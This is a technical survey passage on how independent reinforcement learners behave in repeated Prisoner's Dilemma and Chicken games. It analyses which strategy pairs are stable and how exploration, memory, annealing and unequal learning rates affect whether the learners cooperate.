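This happens because the agents leave defection faster than they leave cooperation. While both mostly cooperate, they rarely update the value of defecting, so it rises slowly. Once it exceeds the value of cooperating, both switch to defection, earn little, and quickly lower it again. The calculation assumes that the agents start with identical values and so switch together. Such correlation also matters for pricing algorithms. The calculation also requires high starting values, whereas in the simulations of Goll and colleagues high starting values prevented long cooperation. Geng and colleagues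 attribute the cooperation to biased estimates and too little exploration, since either agent would still earn more by defecting.

### Cycles at high discount factors

In Goll and colleagues' model, the discount factor γ determines whether the agents stay at the fixed point, but not where that point is. At a temperature of T = 1, the fixed point is stable up to a γ of about 0.75, and all pairs eventually reach it. Above that threshold, even a tiny difference between the agents' policies grows until the pair enters a lasting cycle. Two identical agents would still reach the fixed point at γ = 0.8, but random experience soon makes real learners differ. The threshold depends on the temperature.

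A run with γ = 0.8 shows how the cycle starts. The agents began with cooperation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48 and values near zero. Defection paid more, so its value grew faster for both, and agent 2 soon stopped cooperating almost entirely. Against a constant defector, agent 1's values settle at 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so it cooperates 27% of the time. Agent 2's values should then be about 9.1 and 10.4, close enough for it to cooperate in more than 20% of rounds. But agent 2 almost never cooperated, so its value for cooperating took about 70,000 steps to catch up.

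Once agent 2 began to cooperate again, agent 1's rewards rose. Because agent 1 mostly defected, its value for defecting rose much faster than its value for cooperating, and its cooperation fell to almost zero. That lowered agent 2's rewards. Agent 2's value for defecting dropped quickly, while its rarely updated value for cooperating stayed high, so agent 2 cooperated more. The agents had now swapped roles, and the process repeated faster, with each agent always adjusting to a partner that had already changed.

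High discount factors amplify these swings. If the partner becomes 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate, defecting earns 0.4 points more per round. If the change lasts, the long-run value of always defecting rises by 0.4 at γ = 0 but by 2 at γ = 0.8. That is a large change for an agent whose choices are sensitive to differences of about one point. Putting more weight on the future does not encourage reciprocity here, because agents without memory cannot respond to what their partner did.

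### Does a moving target cause defection?

A Q-learner that meets the conditions of the convergence theorem is certain to learn to defect against any fixed partner that ignores history, because defecting is the best response to such a partner. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* attributes greedy behaviour and mutual defection to the non-stationarity that independent learning introduces, but if this were the main cause, defection should be less likely against a partner that does not learn. A fixed partner did draw selfish learners into cooperation in the experiments of Morri and colleagues, but it did so because it punished defection.

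Goll and colleagues' comparison also tests the claim, but both agents learn in every version and only the speed of the updates differs. When agents keep the values of both actions up to date, they reach the mostly defecting fixed point within a few hundred steps. When they neglect one action, they may cooperate for millions of steps or cycle. The delay can also temporarily increase defection. During the 70,000 steps in which agent 2 hardly cooperated, the pair's average cooperation was about 13%, below the 23% at the fixed point. The moving target thus affects when agents defect and whether they settle, but the payoffs make defecting the better choice in every round.

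When agents have no reason to defect, a moving target mainly makes learning slower or less reliable. *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents* (2022) compared having one learning node with having two in a network that forwards data packets, where all the other nodes already had the best route. A node converged faster and performed better when it learned alone than when another node was also learning.

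Independent learners often do well in practice despite having no convergence guarantee. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2021) compared them with specialised multi-agent methods in four games, without tuning either. In Pong, independent DQN came a close second to a method that models its opponent. It also did well in a cooperative version of Space Invaders, though a method with centralised training did better. In a game where two agents had to tell each other where to go, independent learners fell behind unless their network had memory. Most of these agents shared one network, which makes them less independent than the learners discussed so far.

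The independent learners did worst in a chase where three slow predators had to work together to catch a faster prey. They learned to play well individually but not to cooperate. All three predators received the same reward, so none could gain at the others' expense, which makes this a coordination failure rather than defection.

A weaker version of the claim is correct for repeated games with memory. The payoffs lead a pair of learners into defection, but a naive learner's failure to anticipate its partner's learning can keep them there.

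## Which equilibrium learning reaches when agents remember

Some strategies with one round of memory can sustain cooperation even between two naive learners. A deterministic strategy picks an action for each of the four outcomes of the last round, which gives 16 strategies and 256 pairs.

A pair of strategies is stable if small errors in the agents' Q-values die out. Geng and colleagues proved that a pair is stable under epsilon-greedy Q-learning when each agent's strategy picks the strictly better action in every state, given what its partner does. The same test works for actor-critic learning, a policy-gradient method in which the agent also learns values. The test includes states the pair would not normally reach, because exploration sometimes takes the agents there.

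### The three stable pairs

Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked each of the 16 strategies against a copy of itself. Only three can be stable over a range of discount factors. The table shows what each one does and the discount factor it needs to be stable without exploration, for the running example and for the common payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1.

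| Strategy | After mutual cooperation | After only one cooperated | After mutual defection | Discount factor, temptation 4 | Discount factor, temptation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Any | Any |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Above 1/3 | Above 1/2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Above 1/2 | None |

Always defect is stable because a constant defector ignores history, and defecting is always the best response to such a partner.

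Under grim trigger, an agent that keeps cooperating earns 3/(1 − γ). If it defects, it earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, or 4 + γ/(1 − γ) in total. Cooperating is better when 3 > 4 − 3γ, or γ > 1/3. After any outcome other than mutual cooperation, the partner will defect whatever the agent does, so the agent should defect too.

Win-stay, lose-shift punishes a defection for only one round. The defector earns 4, then both agents defect and each earn 1, and then cooperation resumes. Only the first two rounds differ from steady cooperation, so the agent compares 4 + γ with 3 + 3γ, and cooperating is better when γ > 1/2. The same comparison applies after mutual defection, because the partner will cooperate next. After a round in which only one agent cooperated, the partner will defect next. Defecting too earns 1 and restores cooperation in the following round, while cooperating earns 0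 and delays it.

For other payoffs, the thresholds are (T − R)/(T − P) for grim trigger and (T − R)/(R − P) for win-stay, lose-shift. Raising the temptation payoff from 4 to 5 changes the second comparison to 5 + γ against 3 + 3γ, so cooperation would be better only if γ were above 1. Even a defector that does not discount then loses no more from a single round of punishment than it gained by defecting. The second threshold is also 1 in the game Foerster and colleagues used to compare naive and LOLA learners, because the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 0. This means their naive learners had no stable win-stay, lose-shift pair to find.

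*Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in symmetric two-player, two-action games* (2021) used computer algebra to find every possible equilibrium pair in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken (also called hawk-dove). Win-stay, lose-shift is the only pair that can be an equilibrium in all three games.

### Why tit-for-tat is not stable

Tit-for-tat is the best-known cooperative strategy, but it is not the best response to itself in every state. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and one defects by accident. Each then copies the other's last move, so they take turns exploiting each other and average 2 points a round instead of 3. Either could end this by cooperating twice in a row, and a patient agent would gain by doing so.

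In the running example, cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner earns one point less than defecting in the current round and three points more in the next, whatever happened before. The agent should therefore cooperate in every state if γ is above 1/3 and defect in every state if it is below. Tit-for-tat cooperates in some states and defects in others, so it can be optimal only at γ = 1/3, where the two actions are worth the same. For games in which T + S differs from R + P, Usui and Ueda found no discount factor at which tit-for-tat is optimal against itself.

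Two naive learners cannot stay at tit-for-tat, even with a high discount factor. One learns to cooperate unconditionally, and the other's best response is then to defect.

### What exploration does to the thresholds

Barfuss and Meylahn worked out how exploration changes these conditions. Their agents use Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that replaces the value of the best next action with the average value under the agent's own policy, including its random moves. With payoffs rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, win-stay, lose-shift is stable when

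γ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²]

Subtracting 1 from each payoff in the running example and halving the result gives T = 1.5 and S = −0.5. The second term in the numerator is then zero, and the condition becomes

γ > 0.5/(1 − ε)²

The threshold discount factor rises from 0.5 without exploration to 0.62 at an exploration rate of 0.1 and 0.78 at 0.2. It reaches 1 at a rate of about 0.29, and above that no discount factor is high enough. For ordinary Q-learning, the same calculation gives an exploration limit of about 0.23.

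The factor (1 − ε) appears twice because exploration weakens the incentive to cooperate in two ways. The partner rewards matching moves, but because it sometimes moves at random, cooperating after mutual cooperation raises the chance of a match by only 1 − ε. Exploration also lowers the next-round advantage of a match from 2 points to 2(1 − ε), because either agent may then fail to cooperate.

Grim trigger needs a discount factor of only 0.38 at an exploration rate of 0.1, but it does not keep agents cooperating. Each round has about a 10% chance that at least one agent defects at random, which ends cooperation. Cooperation restarts only if both agents cooperate at random in the same round, which has a 0.25% chance. Barfuss and Meylahn therefore count only win-stay, lose-shift as robust cooperation.

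Grim trigger can also become unstable when agents care a lot about the future, as Barfuss and Meylahn found, and Geng and colleagues found too. After cooperation breaks down, an agent that cooperates has a small chance of meeting a partner that cooperates at random, which would restart a run of cooperation. If the discount factor γ is high enough, that chance is worth more than the payoff point lost by trying. In the running example, this happens for ordinary Q-learners with an exploration rate of 0.1 when γ is above about 0.97.

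### From starting points to equilibria

In the running example at γ = 0.96 with little exploration, always defect and win-stay, lose-shift are both stable. Which one a pair learns depends on where it starts and how it updates. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends at that outcome.

Learning can also settle on a strategy that theory rules out. Usui and Ueda trained a Q-learner against a fixed grim-trigger partner, with payoffs 4, 0, 6 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.2. Grim trigger is an equilibrium in that game only if the discount factor is at least 0.4, so the learner should have defected, but it learned grim trigger. Its first defection ended cooperation for good, so it updated the value of defecting after mutual cooperation only once. At a learning rate of 0.2, that update raised the value from 0 to about 1.2, well below the value of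 cooperating. When the partner made random mistakes in 1% of rounds, mutual cooperation could return, and the learner learned to defect.

Barfuss and Meylahn measured how often learning leads to win-stay, lose-shift in three versions of the process. In the simplest, both agents know each other's current strategy and switch at once to the best response, which corresponds to a learning rate of 1. They found that at most 4 of the 256 starting pairs of strategies (1.6%) end at win-stay, lose-shift, for any payoffs, discount factor and exploration rate. In one of the four, both agents already play win-stay, lose-shift. An agent's best response depends only on its partner's strategy, so both starting strategies must lead to win-stay, lose-shift, and at most 2 of the 16 strategies do.

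They then kept the information perfect but lowered the agents' learning rates, so that each update moved the Q-values only part of the way to their new targets. From 250 random sets of starting values, with a discount factor of 0.99, up to 40–50% of pairs reached win-stay, lose-shift, but only when the learning and exploration rates were both below about 0.1. When either rate was higher, more than half of the starting points led to always defect. Slower learning probably helps because an agent no longer discards everything it has learned each time its partner changes strategy.

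In the final experiment, the agents learned from samples, in batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds. The share of pairs playing win-stay, lose-shift rose steadily to over 80% of 1,000 runs. The learning rate was 0.3, which leads mostly to defection when agents have perfect information, so sampling noise must have made a large difference.

When the agents learned in batches, high levels of cooperation took on the order of 100,000 rounds, or a few dozen updates, to emerge. When they updated after every round, it took about a million rounds, though that experiment also used lower learning and exploration rates. A researcher who stopped much earlier could conclude that such agents do not learn to cooperate. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect this happened in an influential early study by Sandholm and Crites, which they think used too few rounds and too little exploration.

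### Why noise can favour cooperation

Noise matters because agents have little information about what they rarely do. Suppose both agents always defect, apart from exploring at a rate of 0.1. In a batch of 4,096 rounds, mutual cooperation then occurs about 10 times, and each agent cooperates again after only one in 20 of those. Its estimate of what cooperating again would earn therefore rests on one observation per batch, or none. If the partner also cooperated in that round, the observation can make cooperation look better than defection and move the agent to a different strategy. Geng and colleagues show that this noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so small batches help agents escape defection sooner.

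Noise can push a cooperating pair out of its equilibrium in the same way, so pairs tend to end up in whichever equilibrium is harder to leave. In the runs with batches, the shares of pairs at always defect and grim trigger rose and then fell, while the share at win-stay, lose-shift kept rising. Barfuss and Meylahn took this as a sign that win-stay, lose-shift was the most stable of the three for their payoffs.

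Meylahn and Schäfer turned this idea into a rule. For each equilibrium, they find the state where the better action has the smallest advantage, because errors are most likely to make the worse action look better there. They predict that agents will spend more time in the equilibrium whose smallest advantage is larger. For always defect, this advantage is P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector. For win-stay, lose-shift without exploration, it is γ(R − P) − (T − R), the loss from punishment minus the gain from defecting.

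The table applies the rule to the two games that Barfuss and Meylahn used and to the running example. Payoffs are rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, with γ = 0.99.

| Game | Margin for win-stay, lose-shift | Margin for always defect |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1.5, S = −0.2 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| T = 1.25, S = −0.25 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Running example (T = 1.5, S = −0.5) | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Cooperation has a clear advantage in both of their games but none in the running example, where a player loses more by cooperating with a defector. Exploration further reduces the margin for win-stay, lose-shift. According to the full formula, always defect is at least as stable as win-stay, lose-shift in the running example at every discount factor and exploration rate. We should therefore not expect the result of over 80% cooperation to hold there, even though win-stay, lose-shift is stable.

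Meylahn and Schäfer tested the rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with 200 million rounds in each run. They scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer earns at most 0.5. The rule scored about 0.91 at predicting whether agents would mostly use cooperative strategies. When the predictions were compared with the agents' actions instead, it scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would take up most rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation. It is therefore better at predicting when mutual defection stops taking up most rounds than how much cooperation replaces it. Grim trigger was almost absent from the simulations. The rule is rough because it ignores differences in the size of the fluctuations, and the tests covered discount factors only up to 0.85.

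The sucker's payoff S matters for this comparison, although it appears in neither of the thresholds for stability without exploration. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It compared how strongly a population that mixes grim trigger and always defect is drawn towards each strategy, a measure that also depends on S. In simulations of Q-learners with one round of memory, cooperative strategies began to spread only when the pull towards cooperation exceeded the pull towards defection by a critical ratio. This ratio grows with the discount factor and includes a correction for exploration that Schaefer fitted to the simulations. The condition is stricter than requiring that a cooperative equilibrium exist. Cooperation rates among the Q-learners also correlated with those of people in laboratory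 versions of the game, with coefficients above 0.8.

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) develops a more general theory of how exploration selects among the outcomes a repeated game can sustain. It analyses which outcomes persist under small random disturbances and uses the results to explain why pricing algorithms may keep colluding.

In these studies, always defect is the only equilibrium that is stable for all Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, discount factors and exploration rates. Early training also usually leads towards it, so it is the default outcome. Agents learn to cooperate only if the payoffs and learning settings make win-stay, lose-shift stable, and if they have either a favourable start or enough noise and time to escape from defection.

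### What may not carry over to deep networks

These results come from two agents, each with a separate table entry for each action in each of four states. The stability test also applies to tabular actor-critic learners, but the basins of attraction depend on the details of the learning rule. Barfuss and Meylahn studied only epsilon-greedy exploration and note that learners with Boltzmann policies could behave differently.

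Updating a neural network after mutual defection also changes its estimates for other states, so the margins that keep a table-based pair in place may not do the same for a pair of networks. Win-stay, lose-shift is also harder to represent than always defect or grim trigger. It cooperates only if both agents made the same move in the previous round, and a network that receives the two moves as inputs needs at least one hidden layer to learn this rule. The other two strategies need none.

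Slow learning is another obstacle to cooperation. Agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma needed 100,000 rounds or more to learn when to cooperate, even though each round was a single choice between two actions. Agents would probably need longer in a game such as Clean Up, where they must also learn how to cooperate.

The evidence from neural networks is mixed. Garcia Segura and colleagues' language models defected against each other, which agrees with the prediction that noise does not favour cooperation in the running example, but their training differed too much from Q-learning for the result to test that prediction. The deep Q-learners in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* cooperated, but they were trained by self-play, so both players always changed strategy together.

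## Exploration as a cost on cooperation

Agents have to explore to learn what reward cooperation brings, but each random move can disrupt cooperation they have already learned. With two actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, an agent takes the action with the lower estimated value in 5% of rounds. How much harm these moves do depends on how the pair's strategies respond to them.

### The cost of accidents

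In a grim-trigger pair, mutual cooperation continues with probability 0.95² = 0.9025 and, once broken, restarts with probability 0.05² = 0.0025 in each round. The long-run share of rounds with mutual cooperation, x, therefore satisfies

x = 0.9025x + 0.0025(1 − x)

which gives x = 0.025, so both agents cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds.

Two agents that play win-stay, lose-shift recover much faster. Each cooperates if their last moves matched and defects otherwise, so both always intend the same action. Their moves match when neither or both have an accident, which happens in 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 90.5% of rounds. They both cooperate in 0.905 × 0.9025 + 0.095 × 0.0025, or about 82%, of rounds.

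In the running example, agents earn an average of 2.9 points when both intend to cooperate and 1.1 when both intend to defect. The grim-trigger pair therefore averages 0.025 × 2.9 + 0.975 × 1.1 ≈ 1.15 points per agent, and the win-stay, lose-shift pair averages 0.905 × 2.9 + 0.095 × 1.1 ≈ 2.73. The table gives the averages for other exploration rates.

| Exploration rate | Grim trigger: mutual cooperation | Grim trigger: reward | Win-stay, lose-shift: mutual cooperation | Win-stay, lose-shift: reward | Always defect: reward |
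|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25% | 1.01 | 98% | 2.97 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 1.15 | 82% | 2.73 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 1.28 | 67% | 2.51 | 1.20 |

Less exploration helps the win-stay, lose-shift pair but not the grim-trigger pair, whose share of rounds spent in mutual cooperation is always a quarter of the exploration rate. At a rate of 0.01, the grim-trigger pair cooperates for about 100 rounds on average, then takes about 40,000 rounds to start cooperating again.

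These figures are for fixed strategies, but exploration also makes win-stay, lose-shift less stable relative to always defect. In a game with T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1 and S = 0, the rule Meylahn and Schäfer use to compare the two strategies favours win-stay, lose-shift when the discount factor is above 0.43 without exploration, 0.54 at an exploration rate of 0.1 and 0.71 at a rate of 0.2.

### A large population with one network

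In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) measured the effect in a much larger group of 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid whose edges wrap around. In each step, every agent chose one action, played it against its four neighbours and received the average payoff. Two cooperators each got 1, and two defectors each got 0. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 1 + h and the cooperator got −h, where h is the harshness of the payoffs. The main tests covered values of h from 0.1 to 0.4. The running example has a harshness of 0.5 on this scale.

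A single deep Q-network chose moves for all 900 agents, based on each agent's last move and those of its neighbours. It learned from every agent's experience, so the agents were not fully independent learners, although each experience contained only one agent's reward. The agents used Boltzmann exploration, with a temperature that fell steadily over 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee measured exploration by the average temperature in the first half of this decline. They then switched off learning and recorded cooperation for 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.1, using 30 random seeds for each setting.

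Cooperation fell steadily as agents explored more or as the payoffs became harsher. When agents explored little, they cooperated at a high rate even under the harsher payoffs. Cooperation also fell with exploration in populations of 1,600 and 2,500 agents, and with different discount factors, network sizes and optimisers. Old experiences in the replay buffer probably did not cause this decline, because 900 agents produce enough experiences to fill the 90,000-experience buffer in 100 steps.

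Weng and Lee also examined the network's Q-values at a harshness of 0.25. As exploration increased, the average gap between the values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero, while the values stayed within a normal range. Training had therefore converged, but to nearly equal values for the two actions. The shrinking gap cannot be the whole explanation, since an agent that valued both actions equally would still cooperate half the time.

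Weng and Lee conclude that a single shared network cannot represent cooperation properly when so many agents explore at once. They reject an explanation based on incentives alone, because cooperation fell even when the payoffs stayed the same. But exploration also changes incentives, because defection is the best response to neighbours that move at random. A high temperature early in training could therefore teach agents to defect whether or not they share a network.

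One of Weng and Lee's checks is also unclear. They report that cooperation still declined when agents always took the higher-valued action during evaluation, but they give the temperature for this test as 1, which would make the agents more random than in the main experiment.

They then tried two changes. The first divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. To compare the two designs, Weng and Lee looked for the harshest payoffs at which cooperation stayed above a set level. They set this level at 55% for the single network but only 15% for the groups, which cooperated much less to begin with. With one network, the payoff limit fell steadily as exploration increased, whereas with ten it fell at first and then partly recovered. They present this as evidence that grouping protects cooperation. Grouping did make cooperation less sensitive to exploration, but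 it also made it much rarer.

The second change gave the network information about how far training had progressed, much like the "fingerprints" that Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues added to replayed experience. Adding only the current temperature raised cooperation slightly at low and medium exploration but reduced it at high exploration. Adding only a measure of training progress raised cooperation a lot, but only within a narrow range. With both signals, cooperation rose slightly as exploration increased, instead of falling. This supports the idea that agents do worse when they cannot tell early, noisy behaviour from later behaviour.

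Weng and Lee's evidence on network structure is weaker than their abstract suggests. Agents with four randomly chosen neighbours cooperated almost exactly as much as agents on the grid, as did agents in a network made up of clusters, although the abstract states that random networks eliminate cooperation. Cooperation was low at every exploration level only in small-world networks, which combine mostly local links with a few long-range ones. Weng and Lee attribute this to the long-range links, but a random network has many more of them. Small-world networks also usually give agents different numbers of neighbours, which may not suit a Q-network designed for four.

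### How exploration can remove the pull of defection

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied a case in which exploration helps. Two agents play in an environment that is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state, an agent can give up 1 point to give its partner 5. The environment stays prosperous if both cooperate, but any defection degrades it. Both agents then earn nothing until it recovers, and it has a 5% chance of recovering in each round whatever they do. A single defection therefore leaves both agents without income for an average of 20 rounds.

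The agents use actor-critic learning with entropy regularisation. Each agent maximises the value of its actions plus η times the entropy of its policy, a measure of randomness that is highest when it chooses both actions equally often. A higher η therefore means more exploration. If z is an agent's log-odds of cooperating in the prosperous state, learning changes it at the rate

dz/dt = D − ηz

where D is the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting, given both agents' current policies. Without exploration, z adds up every past difference in value, so an agent that has favoured defection for a long time is slow to change. The term −ηz acts like a spring that pulls the agent back towards choosing both actions equally, and past differences lose their influence over a time of about 1/η. The agent can keep a strong preference only if the action it prefers continues to be worth more.

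The agent's policy stops changing when z = D/η. If defecting is worth one point more, so that D = −1, the agent cooperates 12% of the time at η = 0.5 and 34% at η = 1.5. But in this game D rises as both agents cooperate more, because the prosperous state lasts longer and is worth more to protect. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating becomes the better action once both agents cooperate more than about 48% of the time. Solving the equation for two agents with the same policy gives the stable levels of cooperation below.

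| Exploration strength η | Stable probability of cooperating in the prosperous state |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% or nearly 100%, depending on the start |
| 1.5 | Nearly 100% from any start |
| 3 | 52% or nearly 100%, depending on the start |
| 5.5 | 51% from any start |

With weak exploration, agents that start close to defection stay there. At η = 1.5, exploration pulls them towards more cooperation. D then increases, and they continue to near-full cooperation. Stronger exploration also pulls cooperating agents back towards random choice, and at η = 5.5 high cooperation is no longer stable.

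The result depends on how much the environment rewards restraint. In the running example without memory, D is −1 whatever the partner does, so an agent whose policy has stopped changing cooperates less than half the time at every η. Geng and colleagues likewise write that exploration gives cooperation no payoff advantage of its own. Their equation also assumes that agents know the exact values of both actions under the current policies, but real learners have to estimate these values from the same noisy play.

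### Escape and collapse in the same learners

*Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) found both effects in a single pair of learners. Two Q-learners without memory played a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 2, S = −0.5, T = 2.5 and P = 1. Their initial Q-values were slightly higher for defection than for cooperation, and each of the 90 simulations lasted 10,000 rounds. The table shows the results for a learning rate of 0.5.

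| Exploration rate | Pairs that left mutual defection | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 4% | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 27% | 1.11 |
| 0.075 | 67% | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 1.16 |
| 0.15 | 100% | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 1.07 |

In this game, the average reward minus 1 equals the share of rounds with mutual cooperation. This share peaked at 18% and then fell, even as more pairs escaped.

An agent that tries cooperating alone earns −0.5, while its partner earns 2.5 and comes to value defecting even more. To escape mutual defection, both agents must try cooperating in the same round, usually several times within a short period. Two agents that otherwise always defect will both cooperate in about 25 of 10,000 rounds at an exploration rate of 0.1, but in fewer than 2 at 0.025. They must also learn quickly enough for these few rounds to matter. At a learning rate of 0.1, no pair escaped at any exploration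 rate up to 0.2. However, the quick learning and frequent exploration that help agents start cooperating also make their cooperation short-lived.

Exploration was purely harmful to cooperation when the agents had another way out of mutual defection. In a version with random payoffs that rose and fell together for both agents, a run of low payoffs could lower both agents' value estimates for defection at once. In this version, mutual cooperation fell from 48% of rounds at an exploration rate of 0.05 to 8% at 0.2. When each agent's payoffs varied independently, their value estimates rarely moved together, and mutual cooperation stayed below 10% at every exploration rate tested.

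Compte also tested a remedy that leaves exploration unchanged, in which an agent adds a small bonus to its value for cooperating when it chooses an action. At an exploration rate of 0.1 in the original game, mutual cooperation rose from 16% of rounds to 74% when both agents used a bonus of 0.04. When only one agent added the bonus, its own reward still rose from 1.16 to 1.45. Long spells of mutual defection therefore reduced an agent's reward enough that even a selfish designer would want to prevent them.

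### Timing and annealing

Exploration helps agents that are stuck in defection but harms those that already cooperate, so an obvious compromise is to lower it during training, which is called annealing. In the simulations for *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues lowered the exploration rate from 1 to 0.01. Pairs of agents with one round of memory started with the strategy of always defecting and moved to win-stay, lose-shift.

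The payoffs in that game favoured cooperation. Each agent could give up 1 point so that the other received 5, so an agent that defected gained only 1 point and then lost 4 in a round of mutual defection. In the running example, the defector loses 2 points from the same punishment. The discount factor was 0.999, so the agents gave the punishment almost full weight.

Weng and Lee also annealed exploration, but their agents cooperated less when it started higher. This may be partly because the temperature kept falling until training ended, so a higher start left less time for learning at low temperatures. If the final temperature was close to zero, a run that started at 1 spent only the last tenth of training below 0.1, while one that started at 0.2 spent half of it there. Their measure of exploration therefore does not separate the effect of too much noise early on from the effect of too little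 time to learn afterwards.

Annealing can also preserve cooperation that further learning would destroy. *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) shows that in a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, only strict Nash equilibria survive in the long run when random disturbances are rare. It concludes that cooperation in such games reflects insufficient learning. It also finds that extensive early exploration and discounting inflate Q-values.

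In the running example without memory, inflated values can lead to cooperation. At a discount factor of 0.95, defecting against a partner that moves at random is worth 50 and cooperating is worth 49, but permanent mutual defection is worth only 20. When exploration fades and both agents defect, their values for defecting fall below 49. If both then switch to cooperation at the same time, their values for cooperating rise towards 60, the value of permanent mutual cooperation. If exploration then stops, they may never discover that defecting against a cooperator earns a higher reward.

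When learners have memory, similarly optimistic starting values can lead them to a real equilibrium. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved that Q-learners in self-play can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift if those values are high enough.

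## Unequal learning rates and who exploits whom

Two agents from different designers may learn at different speeds. A learning rate multiplies an agent's gradient without changing its direction, so in a game with a single equilibrium it may affect only the path the agents take to it. When a game has several equilibria, the difference in speed can determine which one they reach and which agent does better there.

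### When speed decides the winner

Two agents without memory always end in mutual defection in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, whatever their learning rates. Suppose both start by cooperating half the time, with a learning rate of 0.01 for agent 1 and 0.001 for agent 2. After 50 updates, agent 1 has stopped cooperating, but agent 2 still cooperates 45% of the time, so agent 1 earns 2.35 points a round and agent 2 earns 0.55. Agent 1's advantage then shrinks as agent 2 cooperates less, and after 500 updates both earn 1 point a round.

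In Chicken, with payoffs R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 0, the faster agent's advantage can be permanent. If agents 1 and 2 cooperate with probabilities p and q, the derivative of agent 1's expected reward with respect to p is 1 − 2q. Defecting therefore has the higher expected reward when the partner cooperates more than half the time, and cooperating does when the partner cooperates less than that. Learning normally ends with one agent always defecting and earning 4, while the other always cooperates and earns 1.

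Suppose both agents start out cooperating with probability 0.7, with learning rates of 0.04 for agent 1 and 0.01 for agent 2. Both cooperate less at first. After about 14 updates, agent 1 drops below 1/2, while agent 2 is still at about 0.67. Agent 2 now earns more by cooperating, so it starts cooperating more again. This gives agent 1 even more reason to defect, and the faster learner ends up exploiting the slower one.

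If both start at 0.3, the roles are reversed. Both cooperate more at first, and agent 1 again crosses 1/2 first. Agent 2 then gets a higher reward by defecting, so the faster learner ends up as the exploited cooperator.

A head start can outweigh speed. For small steps, the first agent to cross is the one with the smaller value of

(distance from 1/2) / √(learning rate)

An agent that learns four times as fast as its partner therefore crosses 1/2 first if it starts less than twice as far from 1/2 as its partner does. If the agents start on opposite sides of 1/2, they move apart immediately and learning speed does not affect the outcome.

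Averaged over all starting points, speed favours neither agent in this version of Chicken. An agent that is four times as fast becomes the exploiter from 75% of the starting points where both are above 1/2, but from only 25% of those where both are below. These two regions are the same size because the threshold is exactly 1/2. In general, the threshold is

(S − P) / [(S − P) + (T − R)]

If R rises to 3.5, the threshold becomes 2/3, and both agents are below it at more starting points. The slower agent then becomes the exploiter from 58% of all starting points.

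Biologists found the same effect in species that depend on each other. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, concluded that the species that evolves more slowly is likely to get the larger share of the benefits. The name contrasts with the Red Queen effect, in which species must evolve quickly to keep up with rivals. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, describe when the result holds. In our notation, their game has T = 2, S = 1, P = 0 and R = k. The slower species does better from most starting points when k is above 1, which puts the threshold above 1/2, and the faster species does better when k is below 1.

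This advantage may not last if random changes continue. Veller and colleagues showed that rare mutations eventually move populations from one equilibrium to the other, so the starting point stops mattering. In the long run, shorter generations neither helped nor harmed a species. Starting points may similarly stop mattering for learners that never stop exploring.

### Slow learners as leaders

If one agent learns much more slowly than the other, the fast agent can reach its best response before the slow one has changed noticeably. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) calls the slow player the leader and the fast player the follower, as in economic models where one firm moves first. The leader is in effect learning against a follower that has always finished adapting to it.

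In Chicken, the outcome then depends only on where the slow agent starts. If it starts above 1/2, its partner quickly learns to defect, and the slow agent learns to cooperate and earns 1. If it starts below 1/2, its partner quickly learns to cooperate, and the slow agent learns to defect and earns 4.

A leader that anticipated this would defect from any starting point. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, the leader's gradient includes a term for how the follower's response changes with the leader's policy. A naive learner influences its partner as a leader would, but its gradient lacks this term however slowly it learns, so it does not use that influence deliberately.

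A large difference in learning rates can also help learning converge. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) proves that two independent policy-gradient learners approach an equilibrium if one uses a much smaller learning rate than the other. With equal rates, they may cycle. For a target error of 0.1, the rates must differ by a factor of roughly 30,000, ignoring constants, and the players must agree in advance which of them will be slow. The guarantee covers only two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, so it does not apply to social dilemmas.

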